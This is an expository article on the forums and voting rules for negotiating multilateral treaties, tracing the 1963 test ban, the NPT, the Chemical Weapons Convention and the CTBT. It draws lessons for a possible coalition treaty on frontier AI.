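# United Nations Forums and Coalition Processes for Making Treaties

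## The forums and how a treaty comes to bind a state

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among several states under international law. Some ban a weapon, and others set common rules for dangers that cross borders, such as nuclear accidents and pandemics. States that want a new treaty must choose where to negotiate it before they can agree on its contents. They can take the subject to a standing forum of the United Nations (UN), to one of the UN's specialized agencies or to a regional organization. A group of willing states can also hold its own talks, with its own membership and rules, which diplomats call a coalition process. Sometimes the great powers draft a text among themselves and then invite all other states to join.

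The choice of forum affects how long a negotiation takes, how many states regard the result as legitimate, and how far the treaty changes the conduct of states that stay outside it. Governments have tried all of these routes since 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests. Their record bears on the open question of whether a coalition of states could limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, if the United States, China or both refused to join. Frontier AI comes mostly from companies in those two countries.

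### From a text to an obligation

The main rules on treaties are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is itself a treaty. Negotiators finished it in 1969, Britain ratified it in 1971, and it entered into force in January 1980, according to the official British edition, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). It now has 119 parties, according to the count attached to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Many of its rules are defaults that negotiators of other treaties can replace with their own.

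Negotiations end with adoption, which DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines as the formal act that fixes the form and content of the text. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, every state that took part in the drafting must normally consent to adoption. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. A conference can therefore decide at the outset to rule out voting on the text, and much of the later bargaining depends on the choice of procedure.

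Adopting a treaty's text does not bind any state. A state becomes bound when it consents, which for most large treaties takes two steps. The state signs, and later, usually after approval at home, it ratifies by depositing a formal document. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that signature subject to ratification does not establish consent, but does create a duty to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, that duty lasts only until the signatory makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that did not sign can still accede, which means accepting the offer to join a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

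The last step is entry into force, when the treaty starts to bind the states that have consented to it. Negotiators usually set a condition for this in the text, most often a minimum number of ratifications. If they set none, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the consent of every negotiating state.

Suppose that 100 states vote to adopt a treaty that needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, and that 80 of them sign it. When it enters into force, the 40 states that have ratified it become parties and must comply with it. The other 60 are non-parties, even though they voted for the text. Of these, the 40 that have signed but not ratified have only the interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and the 20 that never signed have no obligations under it. If one of those 20 accedes five years later, its obligations begin then.

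A state joining a treaty may attach a reservation that excludes or modifies particular provisions, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose. Many treaties also allow states to withdraw.

Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it (a third state) without that state's consent. The commentary *Article 34* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states and treats it as the counterpart of the principle that parties must keep their agreements. Article 35 adds that a third state must accept any obligation expressly and in writing. Parties also cannot force a state to consent, because Article 52 voids any treaty procured by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter.

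The rule has a narrow exception. Article 38 leaves room for a treaty rule to bind states outside the treaty as customary international law, which arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The United States, for example, signed the Vienna Convention and never ratified it, but its government treats much of the text as custom.

Custom gives a coalition only limited help in binding states that stay outside a treaty. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice looked for practice that was extensive and virtually uniform, and that included the states whose interests the rule specially affects. Under a widely accepted doctrine, a state that persistently objects while a custom is forming is also not bound by it. If most of the world agreed to limit frontier AI and the two countries that build most of it openly refused,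 a lawyer would struggle to show that a custom bound either of them. A treaty can still put pressure on outsiders through reputation, markets or the policies of allies.

### Who sits in each forum and how it decides

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 member states, including the five recognized nuclear powers. Non-members have reserved seats at plenary meetings and may submit proposals, but only members make decisions. Under its rules of procedure, the Conference must "conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus" (Conference on Disarmament, 2022), so a proposal passes only if no member formally objects.

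This rule applies long before there is a treaty text to vote on. Members need consensus to adopt each year's agenda and programme of work, to amend the rules (including the consensus rule itself), and to agree the mandate of any negotiating subgroup, which sets what the subgroup may produce and by when. A state that dislikes the idea of a treaty can withhold agreement on the programme of work, and do the same the following January, without ever having to argue against a draft.

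The Conference can produce full multilateral treaties. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, credits the Conference and its predecessors with the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear testing. It has produced none since. Reaching Critical Will's *Conference on Disarmament*, a background page by a disarmament group that follows the body closely, dates the stall to 1996. The members recognized a "longstanding impasse" in a 2022 decision, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026) reprints.

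Whether the consensus rule is to blame is disputed. The Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026) reported that Pakistan, which held the presidency in August 2026, blamed disagreement among the members instead, arguing that the same body had negotiated its landmark treaties under essentially the same rules. The argument has some merit, but the growth in membership weakens it. According to Reaching Critical Will's history, the Conference had 38 members until June 1996, then 61, and 65 from 1999, so the number of states that could block a decision under the same rule rose by about 70 percent. The dates alone cannot show whether the extra vetoes or the worsening relations among the states that held them mattered more.

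Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the Charter of the United Nations, the Assembly may make recommendations, including on disarmament, and those on peace and security need two-thirds of the members present and voting. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, also includes every member and decides by simple majority. The General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* exclude abstentions from the count. If a majority of members is present, a draft that needs a simple majority passes with ten votes in favor and nine against, even if a hundred states abstain.

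A General Assembly resolution does not bind states as a treaty does. However, the Assembly can call a negotiating conference or set up a committee to draft a treaty, give that body a mandate, and open the finished text to all states for signature, and no single state can block these steps.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty to which its parties add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In March 2025 it had 128 parties and four other signatories (UNODA, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*). Any party may propose a protocol on a conventional weapon that the existing ones do not cover (UNODA, *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*). States outside the CCW attend its review conferences only as observers (treaty article in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1984). Decisions require consensus, so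 one participating country's opposition can be enough to stop a new measure (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

A protocol adopted under this procedure still binds only the states that accept it. By UNODA's count, the number of parties ranges from 96 for the original Protocol II, on mines and booby-traps, to 121 for Protocol I, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Not every CCW mandate aims at a protocol. The expert group on autonomous weapons had instructions to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a UNODA meeting document (2025), which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

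The wider UN family includes 15 specialized agencies, by the count in a United Nations booklet. Each has its own member states and its own subject, and the Vienna Convention defers to each organization's rules for treaties adopted within it. The World Health Organization's assembly, for instance, can adopt a convention on health by a two-thirds vote. The IAEA does similar work on nuclear matters, but it stands a little apart from the agencies. A relationship agreement links it to the UN, and it reports to the General Assembly each year, as NTI's *United Nations General Assembly* describes. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.)

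Voting rules also vary among regional organizations. The former Organisation of African Unity gave each member one vote and required two-thirds of its entire membership for a resolution, under rules reproduced by CEHURD (2012), a Ugandan health-rights group. This was stricter than the General Assembly's two-thirds rule because an absence or abstention had the same effect as a vote against. A regional treaty binds the members that consent to it, and some organizations, such as the Council of Europe, also invite states from other regions to join their conventions.

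In a coalition process, a few governments announce an aim, invite states that share it, and choose their own chair and timetable. The process has no standing membership. It ends with a diplomatic conference that adopts a treaty open to all states. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the conference adopts the text by a two-thirds vote unless the participants choose another rule. The landmine ban of 1997 and the cluster munitions ban of 2008 were both made this way.

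### UN auspices and the veto

Whether a treaty is negotiated under UN auspices does not determine whether a single state can block the outcome, though people often confuse the two questions. Three meetings in 2026, all within the UN system, illustrate the difference.

The Disarmament Commission, a General Assembly body in which every member state takes part, works by consensus and does not negotiate binding agreements, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Session, Disarmament Commission Approves by Consensus Draft Reports to General Assembly* (2025). When it met in New York in April, the United States objected to a working group on emerging technologies, arguing that the UN was the wrong place for the subject. The Commission could not adopt its agenda, and the chair suspended the meeting for consultations, Europa Press reported in *Suspendida la sesión de la Comisión de Desarme de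 la ONU* (2026).

In October, 163 states backed a First Committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. A month later, several military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed a treaty mandate at the CCW review conference. The conference agreed only on a two-year process to develop an instrument of undecided legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Both meetings were held under the UN, so UN sponsorship doesn't explain why only the First Committee clearly called for a treaty. The voting rules explain much of this difference, although a vote for a resolution also commits a state to far less than a vote to open treaty negotiations.

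The grid below sorts the main cases by the two questions.

| | Under UN auspices | Outside the UN |
|---|---|---|
| **One state can block the text** | Conference on Disarmament; CCW talks on autonomous weapons | 1963 test ban, drafted by three powers; any agreement on AI between the United States and China alone |
| **No single state can block the text** | Nuclear weapons ban of 2017; the 1996 test-ban treaty once it reached the General Assembly; World Health Organization conventions | Ottawa Process on landmines; Oslo Process on cluster munitions; regional bodies that vote |

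The treaty banning nuclear weapons belongs in the cell for a UN process without a veto. The General Assembly called the conference that negotiated it, every UN member could attend, and the conference adopted the text by vote. This is the treaty people most often misplace, because the absence of nuclear-armed states makes it look like a coalition treaty. Lamola (2026), speaking as South Africa's foreign minister in *2026 High-Level Segment of the Conference on Disarmament*, overstated the Assembly's role when he described the treaty as "adopted successfully by the General Assembly".

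Some placements in the grid are approximate. The Conference on Disarmament is in the UN column, although Reaching Critical Will calls it "independent of the United Nations". The conference reports to the General Assembly, and the Secretary-General appoints its secretary, but it sets its own rules. Bodies that are free to vote often prefer to negotiate by consensus and keep voting as a fallback.

The conditions for entry into force can also restore a state's veto after a treaty is adopted. The 1996 test-ban treaty is still not in force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. Drafters of a treaty on frontier AI would likewise have to choose whether to require American and Chinese ratification. Requiring it would let either country keep the treaty from taking effect for anyone, but if they left it out, the treaty could enter into force without the two countries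 and would bind neither.

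## Treaties drafted by great powers first, then opened to all

The partial test ban of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 both began as texts that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated, with Britain also taking part in 1963. The drafters then invited every other state to join. A few powerful states can settle a text without waiting for 65 or 190 governments, and they are often the states whose conduct matters most. But the other states have little say in the rules, and some refuse to join.

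### Eight years of talks and ten days in Moscow

Fear of radioactive fallout put a test ban on the diplomatic agenda. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific exploded with a force of about 15 megatons, almost double the prediction, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Talks began in May 1955 in a UN subcommittee made up of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The General Assembly took up the issue in a dozen resolutions over the following years, according to the US State Department narrative *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

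The main obstacle was inspection. Instruments outside a country could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet government said the inspectors would be spies. In August 1960 it offered three inspections, while the United States suggested 20, and in November 1961 it withdrew the offer. Two months later its delegates walked out of talks with the United States and Britain after 353 meetings, according to a chronology in TIME.

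The subject then passed to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, a forerunner of the Conference on Disarmament. According to ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, the Committee had five NATO members, five Warsaw Pact members and eight non-aligned members. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand to seven inspections, and the Soviet Union was again hinting that it would accept two or three.

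The three governments that failed to agree in those 353 meetings reached agreement in July 1963, after they narrowed the proposed ban, so limiting the talks to three governments was not enough by itself. On July 2 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, stopped insisting on a ban on all tests. He said that a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space was feasible because it would avoid the question of inspections, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group.

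Talks opened in Moscow on July 15. That day, Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, the American negotiator, and Lord Hailsham, the British one, that he would no longer allow any inspections. They answered that their governments would prefer a full ban but would accept one limited to the three environments. This account comes from the US State Department's *338. Editorial Note*, which summarizes Harriman's telegrams. The negotiators initialed the text on July 25.

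Khrushchev also agreed on the first day to drop France from the Soviet draft as an original signatory, on the understanding that France should join later. The treaty took effect once its original signatories had ratified it, so France, which was building up its own arsenal, could not delay it. Writing on July 18, in the middle of the talks, Harriman suspected that Khrushchev wanted as many states as possible to join in order to isolate China, his rival for leadership of the communist movement.

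The three foreign ministers signed the treaty on August 5, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. It entered into force on October 10, less than three months after the Moscow talks opened. The treaty is open to all states, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a policy group in Washington, now counts 125 parties. Underground tests remained legal as long as they did not spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders.

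The three original parties can also veto any amendment. One-third of the parties can demand a conference to consider an amendment, but passing it takes a majority that includes all three. In August 1988 Mexico, Indonesia, Peru, Sri Lanka, Yugoslavia and Venezuela proposed extending the ban to underground tests. They gathered enough support to force a conference in January 1991, where the United States made clear that it would block the change. A treaty banning all tests came only in 1996, through other forums.

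France and China never signed the 1963 treaty, which left them free to keep testing in the atmosphere. France did so until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty still stopped most fallout at its source, because the states that drafted it had done most of the testing.

### Two identical drafts

The NPT took longer to write. *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2025) gives a detailed American account of how the two powers did it. It is a declassified internal history that the agency's staff began in 1968 and based partly on secret telegrams. Because the agency led the negotiations for Washington, and its history discusses hesitant governments under the heading "Problem Countries", the account is more reliable on what the two powers wanted than on what the other states wanted.

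The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the Geneva committee, and in 1965 each had its own draft treaty. They disagreed mainly about NATO. The United States had been considering a multilateral nuclear force, a fleet that NATO allies would own and crew together, and the Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that gave West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. By September 1966 the Americans were ready to sign a treaty that ruled out the force, as long as they did not have to renounce it openly. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, said that the treaty should state only what it prohibited.

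In December 1966 the negotiators reached tentative agreement on the first two articles, the core of the treaty. Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer the weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help other states make them. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them.

The United States had told its allies about the talks but had not consulted them on the wording, and the West German chancellor publicly attacked the chief American negotiator, William Foster. To calm the allies, the Americans wrote an interpretation arguing that the text did not forbid joint NATO planning or American-controlled warheads on allied soil, because it did not deal with either. Foster gave it to his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin, in April 1967. Roshchin replied only that unilateral interpretations would not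 bind the Soviet Union, and the Americans persuaded the West Germans not to press him further. Both governments could accept the text because neither forced the other to discuss what it left out.

The United States and the Soviet Union found inspection harder to settle. The Americans wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that non-nuclear states did not divert material from civilian reactors to weapons. Five of those states already had inspections under Euratom, the nuclear agency they shared with France, and they feared duplication and industrial espionage. Moscow objected that under Euratom the five would be inspected by their own allies. The two powers decided to proceed without an article on inspection. On August 24, 1967, they submitted identical but separate drafts (UN yearbook) because Moscow had declined to present a joint one. President Lyndon Johnson defended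 the division between states with and without the bomb that day. Johnson (1967) said in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* that the issue was whether nations would agree "to prevent a bad situation from becoming worse".

Over the following months the other members of the committee, and some states outside it, proposed amendments, and the co-chairs decided between themselves which to accept. In December 1967 they left the members' papers out of the committee's report to prevent an early debate in the General Assembly. They settled the inspection article in January 1968 with wording that let the Euratom countries negotiate as a group with the IAEA, and they presented a joint draft on March 11. The other members would not agree to include the draft in the committee's report, so the co-chairs attached it as an annex.

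The two powers were also in a hurry because a rival forum was forming. In 1966 Pakistan had won a General Assembly vote, by 48 to 1 with 59 abstentions, for a conference of states without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both abstained because they feared it would threaten their own talks. A year later 21 countries proposed to hold the conference in March 1968. The two powers could not stop the plan, so they promised to support it if the sponsors waited until August, when they meant to have their treaty already signed.

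The Assembly took up the draft treaty on April 24, 1968. In mid-May the American and Soviet delegations counted only 60 to 80 sure votes for a resolution endorsing it and decided to offer what the agency's history calls "cosmetic changes". They warned a group of Latin American delegates that the Assembly could not reopen the text among 124 states. When an American diplomat told Chile's representative the same thing, the Chilean accused the American of making "arguments of authority". On May 23 the two delegations agreed on four alterations, mainly to the wording on disarmament, peaceful nuclear energy and peaceful nuclear explosions. They also softened the resolution so that the Assembly would commend the treaty rather than endorse it.

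The resolution passed on June 12 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and Brazil, France, India and Spain were among those that abstained. The treaty opened for signature on July 1, and 62 states signed that day.

### What the non-nuclear states won and lost

States without nuclear weapons changed several parts of the treaty, but not its first two articles. The table lists their main demands and the results, based on the agency's history.

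| Demand | States that pressed for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A right to civilian nuclear energy | Most non-nuclear states; Mexico on the later wording | Yes, in Article IV |
| Specific steps toward disarmament | India, Burma, Romania | A duty to negotiate in good faith, in Article VI |
| A time limit on the treaty | Italy, West Germany, Japan | 25 years, then a conference on whether to extend it |
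| Automatic reviews every five years | West Germany, Romania, Spain | Reviews every five years if a majority of parties asks |
| Inspection of the nuclear powers' civilian plants | India, Sweden | No, but the United States and Britain volunteered |
| Their own nuclear explosives for mining or construction | Brazil, India | No, but Article V promises them such explosions as a service |
| A pledge not to use nuclear weapons against them | Many non-aligned states | No |

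The August 1967 drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, as an intention. A UN table matching the 1968 draft articles with those of August 1967 lists no earlier counterpart for Articles V, VI and VII, so the co-chairs added all three during the committee stage. Article VI committed the parties to negotiate on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Sweden later obtained an explicit mention of nuclear disarmament. But the two powers refused to name any particular measure in the article, so the non-nuclear states had nothing to measure progress against.

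The time limit was a more valuable concession. Italy and Japan had suggested letting a party leave if the nuclear powers made no progress on disarmament within five years, but the Americans told the Italians that Moscow would never accept this. The compromise was a conference after 25 years to decide on extending the treaty, which gave the non-nuclear states one occasion when the nuclear powers would need their consent. The non-nuclear states used that occasion in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

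The non-nuclear states fared worst on security guarantees. Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin had proposed a pledge not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had none on their territory. The United States refused because the pledge would have covered India but not West Germany, where it kept warheads. The Soviet Union then rejected an American formula that made no distinction between states with and without nuclear weapons on their territory. In June 1968 the Security Council passed a resolution on aid to victims of nuclear aggression, but by the agency's own account it added nothing to existing duties under the UN Charter.

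### Why two rivals cooperated

While the United States and the Soviet Union were writing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, they were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War and were competing to build missiles. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) explains their cooperation as collusion, in which the two superpowers behaved somewhat like a cartel. In this account, each had seen an ally build the bomb and become harder to manage, France in the American case and China in the Soviet one. Each wanted to stop further spread, but neither wanted to enforce the limits alone while the other let its allies off. Acting together let them share the burden and removed the fear of being exploited.

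Forcing every state to comply would still have been impractical. Coe and Vaynman argue that coercion is feasible only if most states comply willingly, which requires a "grand bargain" that benefits those states. The willing states also need some confidence that the superpowers will restrain their rivals, so in this theory the bargain and the coercion depend on each other.

Much in the American agency's history fits the theory. The Soviet Union lobbied Romania, while the United States lobbied West Germany and Italy. The Soviets were at first willing to accept Egyptian changes to the first two articles, but later joined the Americans in rejecting them. Foster suggested that the two sides consult about key non-nuclear states before either completed its ratification, and Roshchin told him that Moscow would wait for West Germany. China denounced the draft at the time as collusion against it.

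The historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that the theory leaves out too much of the Cold War. Writing alongside Maddux and Macdonald (2017) in *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of scholarly reviews, he gives more weight to the Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. He also argues that the Soviet Union was catching up in nuclear strength, and that each side's ability to destroy the other pushed both to stabilize Europe. The agency's history supports him on West Germany, since the longest disputes were about NATO and Euratom. Soviet fear of West Germany explains what Moscow wanted, but Moscow still needed Washington to discipline its West German ally, which is the kind of exchange that Coe and Vaynman describe.

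They also conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to earlier studies, and they test their theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. This conclusion is harder to establish because many of the states that joined had never wanted nuclear weapons, so their compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's effect.

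### Who joined, and who did not

The NPT entered into force in 1970, after the three depositary governments (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) and 40 other signatories had ratified it. France and China did not join until 1992. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

The American agency's history shows how the two powers brought in reluctant governments. American officials told Australia and Japan how much nuclear research the treaty allowed, and promised Italy that the treaty would still let the United States supply fuel for a nuclear-powered warship. Nigeria decided it could not get a better text and that African states should sign to keep the continent free of nuclear weapons. Other African governments resented American pressure to endorse a treaty that South Africa, which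 was close to having a bomb, was not prepared to sign.

India, Pakistan and Israel each saw a direct threat to their security, and neither benefits nor pressure persuaded them to sign. India had asked for protection against China and for limits on the nuclear powers, and in April 1968 a cabinet committee decided against signing the treaty as it stood. Pakistan would not sign unless India did. Israel said it could not accept a 25-year commitment while surrounded by hostile neighbors with Soviet support. All three now have nuclear weapons, as does North Korea, which joined the treaty but announced its withdrawal in 2003.

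The 1963 and 1968 treaties were made through similar procedures but placed different obligations on their drafters. In 1963 the three drafters restricted their own testing, and most other countries gave up nothing by joining because they had no bombs to test. In 1968 the two drafters kept their weapons and mainly promised not to transfer them, while the other parties gave up the right to have any. Those unequal terms were why the drafters had to make concessions, lobby other governments and hurry. If the United States and China drafted rules on frontier AI together, limits on their own companies would resemble the test ban, and other countries could join without giving up much. Rules that kept frontier systems in American and Chinese hands would resemble the NPT, and governments with AI ambitions of their own would have India's reasons to refuse.

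### The cost of an unequal bargain

After the 1995 extension, the conferences held every five years became the main place where non-nuclear states could press the nuclear powers on Article VI. The conferences adopt a final document by consensus, and they last did so in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without one, as did the next, held in New York from April 27 to May 22, 2026.

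The president of the UN nuclear nonproliferation talks, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, did not say which states had blocked agreement. Before he gave up, negotiators had removed much of the draft's content, including a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", a statement of concern about North Korea's nuclear program, and a call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals that had expired in February. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), an AFP report published by Geo News, gives these details.

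Resentment of the unequal bargain may not have caused the failure. Jiji Press attributed it to differences over nuclear disarmament. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over a single regional issue, Iran, and sees the same pattern in 2015 and 2022. AP's reporting partly supports him. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the document because it referred to the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia had occupied. The 2026 conference opened two months after American and Israeli airstrikes had begun a war with Iran, and the United States and Iran quarreled throughout. This evidence suggests that a consensus rule and a few hostile governments would have been enough to make the conference fail, even if the others had been content with the bargain.

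The dispute over Iran is still partly about the 1968 bargain. Iran claims the right to civilian nuclear energy that Article IV protects, yet it has enriched uranium almost to weapons grade and has kept inspectors away from sites that the United States bombed in 2025. *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 review* (Khotcholava, 2026) found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of that bargain.

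A failed review does not release any party from the treaty, so all 191 remained bound by it. Many non-nuclear states showed their resentment more clearly outside the review conferences. In 2017 they negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, without the nuclear powers.

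## From the Conference on Disarmament to the General Assembly

The Conference on Disarmament produced the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that comes closest to banning a whole class of weapons everywhere. The convention bans making, holding and using chemical weapons, and obliges its 193 parties to destroy any stocks under international inspection. The Conference took up the subject in 1980, argued about inspections for most of the decade, and adopted the text by consensus in September 1992.

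The United States and the Soviet Union held most of the world's chemical weapons, so the other members could not get far until those two had decided what to do with their stocks. On June 1, 1990, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a bilateral accord in Washington to stop production and cut each side's stock to 5,000 tons. Both also meant to keep a small reserve until enough other states had joined the multilateral treaty. To many governments, this looked like the NPT, which lets some states keep weapons that it denies to others. Bush gave up the plan for a reserve in May 1991, and the Conference finished the text 16 months later. The 1990 accord never took effect, but it had shown the other members that the two largest holders were ready to destroy their weapons.

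The Convention needed ratification by any 65 states to take effect. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, which set the starting date at April 29, 1997. States that had not joined by then would have no say in setting up the inspectorate and would face limits on trade in some chemicals. The US Senate gave its approval five days before the deadline. Russia ratified in November, after the treaty had taken effect.

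### The list of 44 states

The Conference's next treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), banned all nuclear test explosions and set a very different condition for entry into force. The Conference had set up a body to work on a test ban in 1982, but disagreement over its mandate delayed progress for years, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*. Substantive talks began in January 1994. Two and a half years later, the members had agreed on most of what the treaty would prohibit, and the hardest remaining question was when it would enter into force.

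*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) gives a detailed account of that dispute. Rebecca Johnson, a former Greenpeace campaigner, reported on the talks from Geneva and later interviewed several of the chief negotiators. She thinks the final clause was a serious mistake, and she is most critical of the British delegation.

The negotiators all knew that the treaty mattered mainly for eight states: the five recognized nuclear powers, plus India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed out of the NPT. China, Russia and Britain insisted that the treaty must not take effect until all eight had ratified it. Most other members wanted a way around a state that refused, and they proposed several:

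- Australia suggested listing the essential states but letting each country that ratified waive the condition for itself. It took the idea from the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which had set up a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America in 1967.
- Austria wanted the states that had ratified to be able to meet after two years and apply the treaty provisionally. The United States objected that a provisional treaty would give inspectors no legal right to enter a suspected violator's territory without its cooperation.
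- Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, proposed that after about five and a half years 75 ratifications would be enough. Any of those states could first call a conference, which would decide by a two-thirds majority, and a state that disagreed could defer its own obligations.

Ramaker's plan came only on June 20, 1996, eight days before his deadline for finishing the text. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected it.

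The British government thought a strict clause would bring in both Pakistan and India. If the treaty could not bind Pakistan without also binding India, Pakistan could safely sign, and India would then hate being alone outside. George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia's nuclear politics, disagreed. He argued in a memo that June that singling India out would make the treaty a "hot-button political issue" there, and that it was self-defeating to depend on a signature that was unlikely to come. He proved right. Pakistan later voted for the treaty but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed.

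It is less clear whether there could have been a treaty without the strict clause. Ramaker feared that China or Russia would reject his whole draft without it. But a former US official told Johnson that, at the height of the dispute, Russia sent Washington a memo suggesting that if the Conference failed, the five nuclear powers should conclude the treaty themselves and open it to others, as in 1963. If the official remembered correctly, Russia could have accepted a treaty that did not require India's ratification. Britain also softened its position, apparently after President Clinton spoke to Prime Minister John Major at a summit in Lyon, but the new instructions reached Geneva too late to change anything.

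Ramaker first tied entry into force to the 37 states that would host key monitoring stations. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the network. He then settled on the 44 members of the newly enlarged Conference that also appeared on the IAEA's lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. Annex 2 of the treaty lists these states, and Article XIV requires all of them to ratify before the treaty enters into force.

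The drafters knew how much leverage a place on the list would give. They worded the criteria to leave out Iraq, because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to be able to hold up the treaty by threatening not to ratify. Their only remedy for delay was a conference of the states that had ratified, to be held three years after the treaty opened for signature. The conference can discuss ways to speed up ratification, but it cannot waive the condition or impose sanctions.

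Governments that did not want to accept limits while a rival remained unbound demanded a list of named states. China wanted to bind India, and Johnson thinks Russia may have wanted India included partly to secure China's participation. In talks on frontier AI, the United States and China could similarly each make their own ratification conditional on the other's.

### How the text got past India

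India had called for an end to nuclear testing as early as 1954, but it objected to this treaty on two main grounds. First, the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm by a fixed date. India had proposed a ten-year deadline and argued that a test ban without one would freeze the existing inequality. Second, India regarded Article XIV as an attempt to coerce it. Ramaker stated on the record that the article created no legal obligation for a state outside the treaty, but India was not reassured.

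In August the United States reopened the supposedly final text to satisfy China, agreeing that an on-site inspection would need at least 30 votes in the treaty's executive council, but nobody reopened it for India. On August 8 the Indian ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, offered to let the treaty take effect after any 65 ratifications and warned that India would otherwise block it. This offer is some evidence that a looser entry-into-force clause could have got the text through the Conference, though many diplomats believed by then that India had already decided to walk away. Even if they were right, a looser clause would have let the treaty take effect without India.

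India blocked the text in the negotiating committee. Then, with Iran's support, it stopped the Conference from sending the UN even a procedural report that did not contain the treaty. The Conference had never before failed to adopt a treaty it had negotiated. On August 22, just before the final meeting closed, the Belgian ambassador interrupted his own speech of thanks to ask for the draft to be issued as an official document. The president of the Conference recorded the decision before anyone could object.

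A few hours later, in New York, Australia asked the General Assembly to take up the same text that had failed in Geneva. India had prepared amendments, including one to Article XIV, but dropped them because Australia's resolution had 127 co-sponsors, more than two-thirds of the UN's members. On September 10 the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. Bhutan, India and Libya voted against. Ghose declared that India would never sign, "not now, nor later", and that the treaty would never enter into force as long as it contained Article XIV.

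Some non-aligned governments worried that the maneuver undermined the Conference's consensus rule and asked that it not become a precedent. Their complaint had some merit because India had accepted the Conference as a forum where it could not be outvoted. But the vote placed no obligation on India, since the UN General Assembly's *CTBT Resolution Adopted by the United Nations General Assembly* (1996) only "calls upon" states to sign the treaty and become parties.

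### Thirty years without entry into force

Tonga's ratification in July 2026 was the 179th, but the treaty still lacks ratifications from nine of the 44 listed states. According to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty therefore has no parties in the strict sense, although far more states have ratified it than most treaties need to enter into force.

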